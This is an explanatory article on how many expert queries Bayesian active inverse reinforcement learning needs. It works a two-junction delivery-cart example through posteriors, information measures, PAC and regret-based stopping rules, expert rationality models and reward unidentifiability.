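# How many expert queries it takes to learn a good policy when the reward is uncertain

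## An agent that knows its world but not its reward

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function, a numerical measure of how good outcomes are, from the behaviour of an expert who acts on it. The learner usually has a complete model of its environment and can predict where each action leads, but it does not know the reward. In the active form of the problem, the learner also chooses what to ask the expert. In each expert query, it asks for an action in a chosen state, a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), a comparison or a rating.

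Expert time is scarce, so it matters how many queries the learner makes before it has a policy, a rule for acting, that comes close to the best one. This number is called the query count, or sample complexity. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to driving and robotics, where errors have serious consequences and dangerous situations may hardly occur in ordinary recordings of human behaviour. A learner that can ask about these situations does not have to wait for them to turn up, but it needs to know how many queries are enough.

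### The decision process

The standard model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. A policy π assigns an action to each state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π.

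Two functions describe the best possible behaviour. V*(s) is the highest value that any policy attains from s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equations tie them together:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), summed over next states s′

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

Given a reward, a computer can solve these equations without the expert. The apprentice policy is the one the learner would follow given the evidence so far. Its regret is the optimal policy's expected return minus the apprentice policy's expected return, both under the true reward. For a fixed starting state s, this is V*(s) − V^π(s).

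Suppose a delivery cart passes two junctions on its way to a depot, turning left or right at each. Both turns at junction 1 lead to junction 2, and both turns at junction 2 lead to the depot, where the run ends. At each junction, one turn gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The learner knows the map but not which turns give the reward. With γ = 0.9, the good turn at junction 2 has a Q* of 1 and the bad turn 0. At junction 1, the good turn has a Q* of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and the bad turn 0.9. A policy that takes the bad turn only at junction 1 therefore has a regret of 1, one that takes it only at junction 2 has a regret of 0.9, and one that takes it at both has a regret of 1.9.

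### From prior to posterior

The Bayesian treatment begins with a prior p(r), a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses what the learner believes before the expert has answered anything. For the cart there are four candidate rewards, one for each combination of paying sides, and each gets probability 1/4. After a set of answers D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r) p(r)

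The factor p(D | r) is the probability of the expert's answers D if r were the true reward, so the learner needs a model of how the expert chooses actions. In the usual model, the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) also assumes that the expert is pursuing reward, not exploring, and that the expert's policy stays the same over time. The second assumption lets the learner treat the answers as independent once the reward is fixed, and multiply their probabilities.

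Let β be ln 4, about 1.39. At either junction, Q* is 1 higher for the good turn than for the bad one, so the expert takes the good turn four times in five. Suppose the expert turns left at junction 1. The two rewards that make left the good turn at junction 1 each rise in probability from 0.25 to 0.4, and the other two each fall to 0.1. The learner's beliefs about junction 2 do not change. If the learner asks again at junction 1 and the expert turns right, the two answers cancel and the learner is back at its prior.

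Few real problems come with only four candidate rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner with no information, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states have negligible reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends for planning tasks with a few valuable goals. They approximate the posterior by drawing samples from it. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw a finite but possibly very large set of rewards from the prior at the start and update the weight on each. Both methods can take a lot of computation, but this doesn't increase the number of expert queries.

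Once the learner has a posterior over rewards, it must still choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir show that it can plan for the posterior mean of the reward as if that were the true reward. This works because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the policy's expected value equals its value under the expected reward. The optimal value V* does not depend on the learner's policy, so the policy with the highest expected value also has the lowest expected regret. They state the theorem for every norm of the vector of losses across states, but the argument establishes it for averages over states, which is the case that matters for expected regret, and not for the loss in the worst state. For the cart, any policy has an expected regret of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 before the first query. After the expert answers "left" once at junction 1, the policy that turns left there has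 an expected regret of 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Regret measures how much reward the agent loses because of the remaining uncertainty. Measuring the uncertainty itself also helps in counting queries, and three quantities from information theory do this. With natural logarithms, their unit is the nat, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x). It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The entropy of the cart's prior is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats, and it falls to about 1.194 nats in the posterior after one "left".

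The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) measures how much p differs from q. The divergence of the cart's posterior from its prior is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193 nats. The order matters, since swapping the two distributions gives 0.223 nats.

Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the average amount by which learning Y lowers the entropy of X. Before the first question at junction 1, "left" and "right" are equally likely answers, and either would lower the entropy of the reward by 0.193 nats, so the mutual information between answer and reward is 0.193 nats. If the expert never made mistakes, it would be ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

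The definition uses an average because a single answer can leave the learner less certain than before, though the expected change in entropy is never an increase. For example, a "right" that contradicts an earlier "left" raises the cart's entropy from 1.194 back to 1.386. Mutual information is also the average divergence from prior to posterior. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to define the expected information gain of a query as the expected logarithm of the ratio between the reward's posterior and prior probabilities.

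When rewards vary continuously, the sum in the entropy becomes an integral, which can be negative and changes when the reward is rescaled. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided these problems by sorting the possible probabilities of each action into bins and computing the entropy over the bins.

### Learning the policy and learning the reward

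Ramachandran and Amir distinguish reward learning, which estimates the reward function as accurately as possible, from apprenticeship learning, which uses the expert's behaviour to decide how the learner should act. Apprenticeship learning can take far fewer queries.

Many rewards share one optimal policy, since doubling every reward, for instance, changes no decision. In Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example, a high reward at any of three states would explain why the expert keeps returning to one part of the process. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this degeneracy and treat it as a central difficulty of the field, because it persists even when the learner has seen the whole policy. A learner that only needs to act doesn't have to tell these rewards apart. Melo and Lopes keep one reward from each group that leads to the same optimal actions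 in every state, and give it the group's combined prior probability.

Suppose the depot also gives a bonus of either 0 or 5, with equal probability, whichever way the cart came. The eight candidate rewards now have ln 8 ≈ 2.079 nats of entropy, while the four candidate policies still have only 1.386 nats. The bonus adds the same amount to both turns, so it doesn't affect the expert's choices. The apprentice could never learn the bonus by asking about turns, and doesn't need to know it. More generally, the optimal policy is a function of the reward (given a rule for breaking ties), so uncertainty about the policy cannot exceed uncertainty about the reward.

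The other reason is that a learner need not know how bad a bad action is. As Bajgar and colleagues note, once the learner has established that one action is worse than another in some state, more detail about the rewards there may not improve the apprentice policy, while a learner that wants the reward still has reason to ask. Suppose the cart has a third option at junction 1, reversing, which ends the run with a reward of either −5 or −10. Every candidate reward rules out reversing, so the apprentice policy doesn't depend on which value is right. An expert with β = ln 4 would reverse about once in 18,000 answers if the reward were −5, and about once in 18 million if it were −10. Starting from even odds, the learner would have to see more than 50,000 answers without a single reversal before it could assign 95% probability to −10.

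In the original cart example this gap disappears, because each of the four rewards has its own optimal policy, so finding either the reward or the policy identifies the other. There are also good reasons to want the reward itself. Sometimes it is the object of study, as in models of animal behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir also call it the most transferable description of a task, since the learner can use it to compute a new policy when the environment changes. If someone built a road that bypassed the depot, the size of the bonus would matter, and a learner that had learned only which turns to take would have to go back to the expert with a different kind of question.

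### How the question arose

Control theorists studied a version of this problem first, when Kalman asked in 1964 which objective a given controller optimises. Russell (1998) brought it into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. The task was to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. This formulation has no prior and no tolerance for error, and the observer cannot choose which behaviour it sees. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms and found that observed behaviour usually fits many reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used a posterior to assign a probability to each of these and no longer required the expert to be infallible, but their learner still could not choose what it observed.

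Lopes and colleagues built a learner that computes how uncertain it is about the expert's policy in each state, then asks about the state where it is most uncertain. They first tried this on a line of 21 positions, where the learner had to move towards the peak of a quadratic reward. The opening demonstration covered the three outermost positions at each end, which left 15 positions undecided and so 16 places where the correct direction could switch from right to left. In the run they report, the learner found the policy after asking about positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Four questions are also what it takes to narrow 16 possibilities to one by repeated halving, which matches the entropy of 16 equally likely places, ln 16 = 4 ln 2 nats.

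Larger simulations showed that the benefit of active learning depends on the prior. In a 15 × 15 grid with a single unknown goal cell, the active learner reached the same error as random questioning with about a third of the samples. In a 10 × 10 grid where every cell had its own unrelated reward, Lopes and colleagues saw no apparent advantage to active learning. Any policy is possible under that prior, so an answer in one cell gives little information about the right action in the next, and the learner has to ask about nearly every cell in any order. The cart is a small version of this second case, because the expert's action at junction 1 gives no information about junction 2.

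Lopes and colleagues ran these tests in simulation and left the theory of when active questioning helps to later work. In 2013, Melo and Lopes published what they believed to be the first active algorithm in the field with a proven bound on its number of queries. Bajgar and colleagues credit Komanduru and Honorio (2021) with the first lower bound on the number of queries any method needs. Bajgar and colleagues also bound the expected number of demonstrations needed from an imperfect expert before the apprentice policy is, with high probability, close to optimal. They describe all earlier theory on query counts as assuming a perfectly rational expert. That seems too strong, since Melo and Lopes had already given the expert a fixed chance of choosing a suboptimal action in each state. The newer result differs in that its expert makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and its guarantee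 concerns the regret of the apprentice policy.

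## Deciding when a policy is good enough

The regret R of the apprentice policy depends on the true reward, which is uncertain. The learner can compute the policy's regret under each candidate reward and use the posterior probabilities of the candidates to get a probability distribution for R. Most standards for a good enough policy are conditions on this distribution. They differ mainly in how they treat large but unlikely losses, and a learner may meet one standard long before it meets another.

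### Standards that use the posterior

The Bayesian PAC criterion ("probably approximately correct") has two settings, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A policy meets it after the answers D if

P(R > ε | D) ≤ δ

The probability is over the posterior, with the answers held fixed. Bajgar and colleagues aim for this guarantee, with regret averaged over the agent's possible starting states.

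Value at risk, a term from finance, is a quantile of the loss. For a level α between 0 and 1,

VaR_α(R) = the smallest z for which P(R ≤ z | D) ≥ α

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) applies value at risk to regret under the reward posterior. With α = 1 − δ, the value at risk is at most ε exactly when the policy meets the PAC criterion. The designer can fix δ and have the learner report the smallest ε for which the policy meets that criterion.

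*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) computes the value at risk for each starting state and requires the largest to fall below ε. This detects high regret in a rare starting state, which an average could hide, but a policy can pass this test and still fail the same test on average regret. Suppose two starting states are equally likely, and each has a regret of 10 with posterior probability 0.08, but never both at once. The value at risk at level 0.9 is zero in each state, but the average regret is 5 with probability 0.16, so its value at risk is 5.

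Expected regret weights each possible loss by its probability:

E[R | D] = Σ p(r | D) R(r), summed over rewards r, where R(r) is the policy's regret under r

A designer can set a ceiling on the expected loss, or compare it with the cost of a query. Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012) take the second approach in *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*. Their agent asks the expert when even its least risky action has an expected loss above a fixed query cost. They assume that the answer removes all the risk, so the rule overstates the value of a query when the expert makes mistakes.

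The last standard, H(r | D) ≤ h, caps the entropy of the posterior over rewards at h and does not involve the policy.

The delivery cart example shows how these quantities change. Suppose every answer so far has been "left" and the apprentice turns left at both junctions.

| Answers at junction 1 | Answers at junction 2 | P(R > 0.5) | Expected regret | VaR at level 0.9 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
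| 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.950 | 1.9 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 1.0 | 1.194 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.529 | 0.509 | 0.9 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.9 | 0.447 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0 | 0.303 |

The policy becomes (0.5, 0.1)-PAC only in the last row. A wrong turn adds at least 0.9 to the regret, so the learner must be at least 90% sure that both turns are right. Two answers at each junction leave a 1 in 17 chance of error at each, or 11.4% overall, which is still above the 10% limit. If ε were 0.95, the learner could accept a wrong turn at junction 2, so it could stop after two answers at junction 1. It would never ask about junction 2, and its expected regret would still be 0.509. The value at risk can also stay the same when the policy improves a lot. It is 0.9 both before and after the two questions at junction 2, although they cut expected regret by more than three quarters.

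### Where the standards disagree

A policy whose regret is 10 with probability 0.08 and otherwise 0 is (0.5, 0.1)-PAC under the posterior, because the probability that its regret exceeds 0.5 is less than 0.1. Its expected regret is 0.08 × 10 = 0.8. A second policy, whose regret is 0.6 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, has a lower expected regret of 0.3 but fails the same PAC test because its regret exceeds 0.5 half the time. The test depends on how likely regret is to exceed ε, but not on how far it exceeds it. The first policy would still pass if its regret of 10 were 10,000 instead, and the second would pass if ε were 0.6.

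A small enough expected regret guarantees the PAC criterion. By Markov's inequality, any quantity X that is never negative satisfies P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a, so an expected regret of at most εδ is sufficient. For (0.5, 0.1), that bound is 0.05. It is not a necessary condition, since the cart meets the criterion with an expected regret of 0.068. The PAC criterion, in turn, limits expected regret only if the possible loss is capped. If regret can never exceed 10, a (0.5, 0.1)-PAC policy has an expected regret of at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45.

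Bajgar and colleagues argue that good expected return may not be enough in safety-critical work, and propose the PAC criterion for such cases. The criterion protects against a rare severe error only if δ is smaller than the probability of that error. With δ = 0.05, the policy that risks a regret of 10 fails the criterion. Brown and Niekum likewise tie the choice of α to how catastrophic a failure could be, and note that values of 0.9 or more are common in practice. To account for the size of the loss beyond the quantile as well, a designer can use conditional value at risk, which is the mean loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Over the worst tenth, it is 8 for the policy that risks a regret of 10 and 0.6 for the other.

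Expected regret is a suitable measure when average performance matters, but it averages over possible rewards. If a company deploys thousands of learners, each with its own user, heavy losses for some learners will average out against no losses for others. Repeated runs by one learner do not have this effect, because a cart that has learned the wrong turn at junction 1 loses 1 on every run.

All of these tests on regret also need a fixed reward scale, because doubling every reward doubles the regret but leaves a tolerance of 0.5 unchanged. Brown and Niekum write the reward as a weighted sum of features and require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the regret by the gap in value between the optimal policy and one that acts at random, so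 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random. The cart's optimal value is 1.9 and its random value is 0.95, so a wrong turn at junction 2 alone, which loses 0.9, scores 0.9/0.95 ≈ 0.95. Dividing by this gap can make trivial losses look large, because the gap is small when the reward makes nearly all policies equally good.

A stopping rule based on entropy doesn't require choosing a tolerance for regret, but entropy is a poor measure of regret. If each outcome in the two examples above corresponds to one candidate reward, the entropy is 0.28 nats for the policy that risks a regret of 10 and 0.69 nats for the policy that risks 0.6, so the entropy is lower where the expected loss is higher. For a similar reason, Brown and colleagues object that the entropy-based method of Lopes and colleagues has no meaningful stopping condition.

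A learner that tries to minimize entropy can also waste questions on rewards that affect no decision, like the depot's bonus. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that gathers food for a person and can ask for ratings of four items. The robot has time for only a few moves, which leaves two routes that could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends only on the apple and the corn, and the robot needs to ask two questions instead of four.

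When a study's goal is to learn the reward itself, low posterior entropy is the right aim, and the study would end too early if it stopped once the policy was good enough. Bajgar and colleagues point out that minimising the expected entropy of the posterior is equivalent to maximising the expected log probability that it gives to the true reward.

### A guarantee for every reward

The standards above are only as reliable as the prior. Suppose a designer gives 99% probability to "right" being the good turn at junction 1, but "left" is actually the good one. With ε = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the learner meets the Bayesian PAC criterion before it has asked the expert anything, turns right, and is certain to lose at least 1. If the prior is accurate, this happens in one case in a hundred, which the criterion allows.

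The worst-case PAC criterion removes this dependence. If π_D is the policy that the learner derives from answers D, it requires that

for every reward r: P(the regret of π_D under r exceeds ε | r) ≤ δ

The probability is now over the data the expert might produce when r is the true reward. The learner needs no prior, but still needs a model of how the expert answers.

A guarantee over the possible data can hold even when the observed data leave serious doubt about the policy. Suppose the cart's learner plans to ask the expert seven times at junction 1 and five times at junction 2, and to follow the majority at each. It makes at least one wrong turn with probability 0.089 whatever the reward, so the plan is worst-case (0.5, 0.1)-PAC. If the answers at junction 2 then split three to two, the posterior probability of a wrong turn there is 0.2, and the policy fails the Bayesian criterion.

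Both criteria imply a weaker one, which averages the failure probability over the prior as well as the data. Theorists have compared this prior-averaged standard with the worst-case one in best-arm identification, a simpler problem where a learner samples several options with noisy payoffs until it can name the best. Jang, Komiyama and Yamazaki (2024), in *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting*, use three web designs to show how a close runner-up makes the best option harder to identify. The number of users needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the top two retention rates, so finding the best design takes about (0.4/0.01)² = 1,600 times as many users when the rates are 0.9, 0.89 and 0.1 as when they are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

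Jang and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian priors, any learner that meets the worst-case standard has an infinite expected sample count when averaged over the prior. A gap smaller than Δ has a probability roughly proportional to Δ, and each such case requires at least about ln(1/δ)/Δ² samples. These cases therefore add at least about ln(1/δ)/Δ to the average, which grows without limit as Δ shrinks. A learner that only has to be right on average over the prior can stop early on near-ties and make its permitted errors there. *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (Huang, Hou and Tan, 2026) shows that the smallest expected count for such a learner grows in proportion to 1/δ. If the learner may also decline to answer in a fixed share of cases, the count grows only as ln(1/δ).

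The average is infinite because the learner must find the exact best option. With a tolerance ε, confusing two options whose values differ by less than ε doesn't count as a failure, so the learner doesn't need to use samples to tell them apart. Jang and colleagues concede this but note that a reasonable ε is often hard to choose in advance. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one response, a uniform-PAC guarantee, which holds for all values of ε at once. A Bayesian learner can compute P(R > ε | D) for every ε from the same posterior.

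Ignoring a good prior can greatly increase the number of demonstrations needed. On simulated grid tasks, Trinh and colleagues calculated that the less demanding of two older, prior-free bounds required 1,624,056 demonstrations to guarantee a normalised regret of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Their own posterior bounds came close to zero within five or six demonstrations on a 5 × 5 grid. The comparison exaggerates the value of the prior, because the older bounds rest on loose inequalities and a learner without a prior may need far fewer demonstrations than they state. *Bayesian Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2022) isolates the effect better, showing that with a fixed number of samples, the bound on the Bayesian learner's error probability falls to zero as the prior narrows.

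Even when the prior is correct, the procedure with the lowest average regret can do poorly in some cases. Komiyama (2022), in *Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification*, found that for some fixed payoffs this procedure's regret does not fall exponentially with the number of samples, whereas other methods' regret can. A designer who trusts the prior and cares about the average can accept this, but one who must answer for each user separately has reason to want the worst-case guarantee, even if it takes more queries.

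### Expected and high-probability query counts

The answers are random, so the number N of queries a learner makes before it meets its standard is random too. Some results, such as *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016), bound the expectation E[N]. Others, such as *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026), give a number T that N exceeds with small probability. The probability that N exceeds T is separate from the probability that the final policy is bad.

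Suppose the cart's learner queries the expert at junction 1 until one answer leads the other by three, then at junction 2 until one answer leads by two. It always stops with a (0.5, 0.1)-PAC policy under the posterior, after about 4.85 + 2.94 ≈ 7.8 queries on average. By Markov's inequality, the probability of needing 78 or more queries is at most 7.8/78 = 0.1, so fewer than 78 are enough with probability at least 0.9. Under the exact distribution, the learner finishes within 11 queries with probability 0.90. Markov's bound is much looser because it uses only the mean, so it must also hold for distributions with far longer tails.

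A bound M on the expected number of queries gives a stronger high-probability guarantee if it holds for any prior, as Bajgar and colleagues state for one of their bounds. By Markov's inequality, the learner is still unfinished after 2M queries with probability at most 1/2. Its posterior then serves as a new prior, so the same argument applies to the next 2M queries. After 14M queries, the probability that the learner is unfinished is at most 1/128, which is below 1%. Applying Markov's inequality only once would require 100M queries to guarantee 1%.

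A high-probability bound on the number of queries does not imply a bound on the expected number, because rare long runs may be long enough to dominate the average. This happens in best-arm identification under the worst-case standard. Huang and colleagues show that when a problem's difficulty is measured in proportion to the samples it needs, the probability of drawing a problem harder than t falls only as 1/√t. Cutting the chance of an overrun by a factor of ten therefore takes about a hundred times the sample budget. The expected number of samples is infinite, even though a finite budget is enough to meet any chosen nonzero chance of an overrun.

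## Modelling the expert and measuring what one answer tells

The learner's model of the expert determines how much one answer changes the learner's beliefs, so it greatly affects how many queries the learner needs.

### Three models of the expert

The simplest expert to model always takes an optimal action, so the apprentice can copy the expert's action in any state where the learner has asked. Bajgar and colleagues note that one answer in each state is then enough to determine the optimal policy. The learner therefore never needs more than |S| queries, and the cart's learner would need two.

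An expert with a fixed error rate η takes the optimal action with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. Melo and Lopes assumed this general kind of expert in their 2013 algorithm. Any answer may be a mistake, so the learner has to ask several times in the same state. The expert is as likely to make a serious mistake as a trivial one, so the errors don't show how much is at stake.

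The expert in the cart example is Boltzmann-rational, so costly mistakes are rarer than minor ones:

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′

Here β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the expert approaches perfect choice. Dividing the probabilities of two actions a and b and taking the logarithm gives

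ln [P(a | s, r) / P(b | s, r)] = β (Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b))

The learner can therefore estimate the difference in value between two actions from how often the expert picks each. If β times the difference is 1, the learner can estimate that product from 100 answers with a standard error of about 0.23. If the product is 5, the expert errs only about once in 150 answers, so the learner needs about 3,000 for the same precision. The cart's penalty for reversing was an extreme case of this.

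Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some problems with one state and two actions, a Boltzmann expert's choice probabilities identify the reward completely, while a perfect expert's policy gives no information about it. This happens, for example, when the possible rewards all favour the same action, each by a different amount. The result applies to the exact probabilities, which the learner can only estimate from many answers.

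In some models, the expert also values having more options later. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) model demonstrations this way in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using what others call the maximum causal entropy model. Such an expert can prefer an action that earns less reward. For example, with β = 1 and no discounting, one action might end the run with a reward of 1 while the other leads to a state with four moves, each worth 0.5. An expert who follows the formula above picks the second action with probability 0.38. The causal entropy expert values it at 0.5 + ln 4 ≈ 1.89 and picks it with probability 0.71.

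A learner can get its model of the expert somewhat wrong and still find the right policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that assumes a Boltzmann expert and knows the real expert's choice probabilities exactly. They show that it recovers the correct optimal policies if the real expert takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often. The expert with a fixed error rate meets this condition if its errors are not too frequent, but the causal entropy expert does not. A learner that assumes a perfect expert can tolerate essentially no error in its model of the expert.

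### The value of one answer

A problem smaller than the cart's is enough to measure what an answer is worth. It has one state and two actions, x and y. One action is better than the other by a known gap, each is equally likely to be the better one, and β × gap = 1. The learner's uncertainty is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or one bit. The expert picks the better action with probability

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.731

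Suppose the expert picks x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is better rises to

(0.5 × 0.731) / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269) = 0.731

and the entropy falls to −0.731 ln 0.731 − 0.269 ln 0.269 ≈ 0.582 nats. If the expert picks y, the entropy falls by the same amount. The first answer therefore yields 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111 nats, or 0.160 bits, about a sixth of what a perfect expert's answer would give.

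The same number comes from looking at the answer instead of the reward:

I(answer; reward) = H(answer) − H(answer | reward)

Before asking, the learner has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about which action the expert will pick. Of this, 0.582 nats comes from the expert's randomness and would remain even if the learner knew the reward.

The information gained from the first answer depends strongly on β. With the gap held fixed, it is 0.030 nats when β × gap is 0.5, 0.328 nats when β × gap is 2, and 0.653 nats when β × gap is 5. When β × gap is small, the gain is close to (β × gap)²/8, so halving β cuts the information per answer to about a quarter.

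How much the learner gains from one answer also depends on what it already believes. Opposite answers cancel, so only the lead matters, meaning the number of answers for one action minus the number for the other.

| Lead | Probability that the leading action is better | Entropy left (nats) | Expected yield of the next answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.088 |
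| 2 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.090 | 0.008 |

As the lead grows, the yield of each answer falls faster than the entropy. At a lead of 0, the next answer removes 16% of the remaining uncertainty on average, and at a lead of 4 it removes 9%. A learner that wants to be nearly certain therefore needs more than 0.693/0.111 ≈ 6.2 queries.

### Limits for each kind of query

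The mutual information between an answer and the reward is at most the entropy of the answer, which is at most the logarithm of the number of possible answers. An action in one state therefore carries at most ln |A| nats of information about the reward. A trajectory of L steps carries at most L ln |A| nats, because the learner already knows how the world responds to each action and so the state transitions add no information about the reward.

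In a comparison, the expert picks the better of two options, so the answer gives at most one bit. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes this as much less than an expert demonstration provides. Ghosal and colleagues also consider stops, where a person watches a planned trajectory and chooses the step at which to end it. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum have the person divide a trajectory into good and bad segments, which amounts to one binary label per action. The limits for a world with four actions and ten-step trajectories are as follows.

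| Query | Expert's answer | Most information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One of four actions | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Trajectory | Ten actions in a row | 10 ln 4 ≈ 13.86 |
| Comparison | One of two trajectories | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Stop | A stopping point from 0 to 10 | ln 11 ≈ 2.40 |
| Critique | Ten labels, good or bad | 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.93 |

Actual yields are lower, since experts make mistakes and some of their choices concern things the learner already knows. When the cart's expert, with β = ln 4, drives from junction 1 to the depot, the run yields 2 × 0.193 = 0.386 nats, the same as a separate question at each junction. In a larger world, a trajectory may spend most of its steps in states where the learner has little left to learn. In their 2024 gridworld tests, Bajgar and colleagues found that a whole trajectory was more useful than a single action, but less useful than as many single actions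 as the trajectory had steps, about nine on average. Which to ask for depends on how much effort each takes from the expert. In one of their two worlds, a trajectory was hardly more useful than a single action, apparently because nearly all the information lay in a few states.

Comparisons can also be more informative than demonstrations, despite their lower limit. Ghosal and colleagues calculated how much information the best available query of each type provides, using the same β for all types. Demonstrations were the most informative at high β, and comparisons were at low β. They attribute this to the many uninformative choices available to the demonstrator.

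In a made-up example with 100 options, one of the first four is worth 1, with equal probability for each, and all the others are worth nothing. With β = 1, an expert who picks freely from all 100 will usually pick one of the 96 irrelevant options, so the answer gives only 0.007 nats of information on average. Asking the expert to compare two of the first four gives 0.055. With β = 5, the free choice gives 0.78 nats and the comparison 0.33.

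*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) found a similar trade-off over time in its gridworld experiments. Demonstrations gave a lot of information at first and then little more, while comparisons gave it more slowly but provided more in the end. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that, when a learner uses both, taking the demonstrations first gives at least as much information as any other order. This is consistent with the result on low β, because the proof doesn't address how many demonstrations are worth collecting.

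### Questions that people can answer

People answer some kinds of query better than others, so β can differ between kinds. Cui and Niekum argue that people find it hard to name the best action in a single state shown without context. They also point out that comparing two whole trajectories is hard when each goes wrong in a different part. Critiques put each action in context, and the person giving them need not understand the robot's controls or be in the same place as the robot.

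Demonstrations suit tasks that people already do fluently. Bajgar and colleagues give the example of driving, where people find it more natural to drive in a simulator for a while than to label many unrelated snapshots. They recommend comparisons for tasks that people struggle to demonstrate well.

Ghosal and colleagues tested seven people on a grid task. The participants answered comparisons almost optimally but did worse at demonstrations. The researchers had deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery, so the study confirms that β can vary with the interface but doesn't show that demonstrations are generally harder.

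The second term of the mutual information, H(answer | reward), accounts for how hard a question is for the expert. If two options are equally good under every candidate reward, the learner can't predict the answer, but all the uncertainty comes from the expert's randomness, so the answer gives no information about the reward. As *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* explains, maximising information gain favours questions that the learner can't predict the answer to but the person can answer easily.

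### What no number of answers can settle

Asking more questions cannot remove the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward with the same value everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so such a reward fits every answer a perfect expert could give.

A Boltzmann expert with a known β narrows the group, because the learner can eventually work out the gap between any two actions in the same state. Skalse and Abate show that the remaining ambiguity has two sources. One is that only the expected reward of an action affects choices, so an action that always gives 1 looks the same as one that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The other is potential shaping, which takes any function Φ of the state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

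r′ = r + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This lowers the Q* of every action in s by Φ(s), so the gaps within each state stay the same. For the cart, set Φ to 10 at junction 2 and 0 elsewhere. The reward for both turns now rises by 9 at junction 1 and falls by 10 at junction 2. The values at junction 1 are still 1.9 and 0.9, and the gap at junction 2 is still 1, so the expert answers as before. The depot's bonus of 5 is also shaping, with Φ equal to −4.5 at junction 1 and −5 at junction 2. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same limit: data from one expert identify the reward only up to a potential that depends on the state. This leaves |S| of the |S| × |A| numbers in a reward table undetermined.

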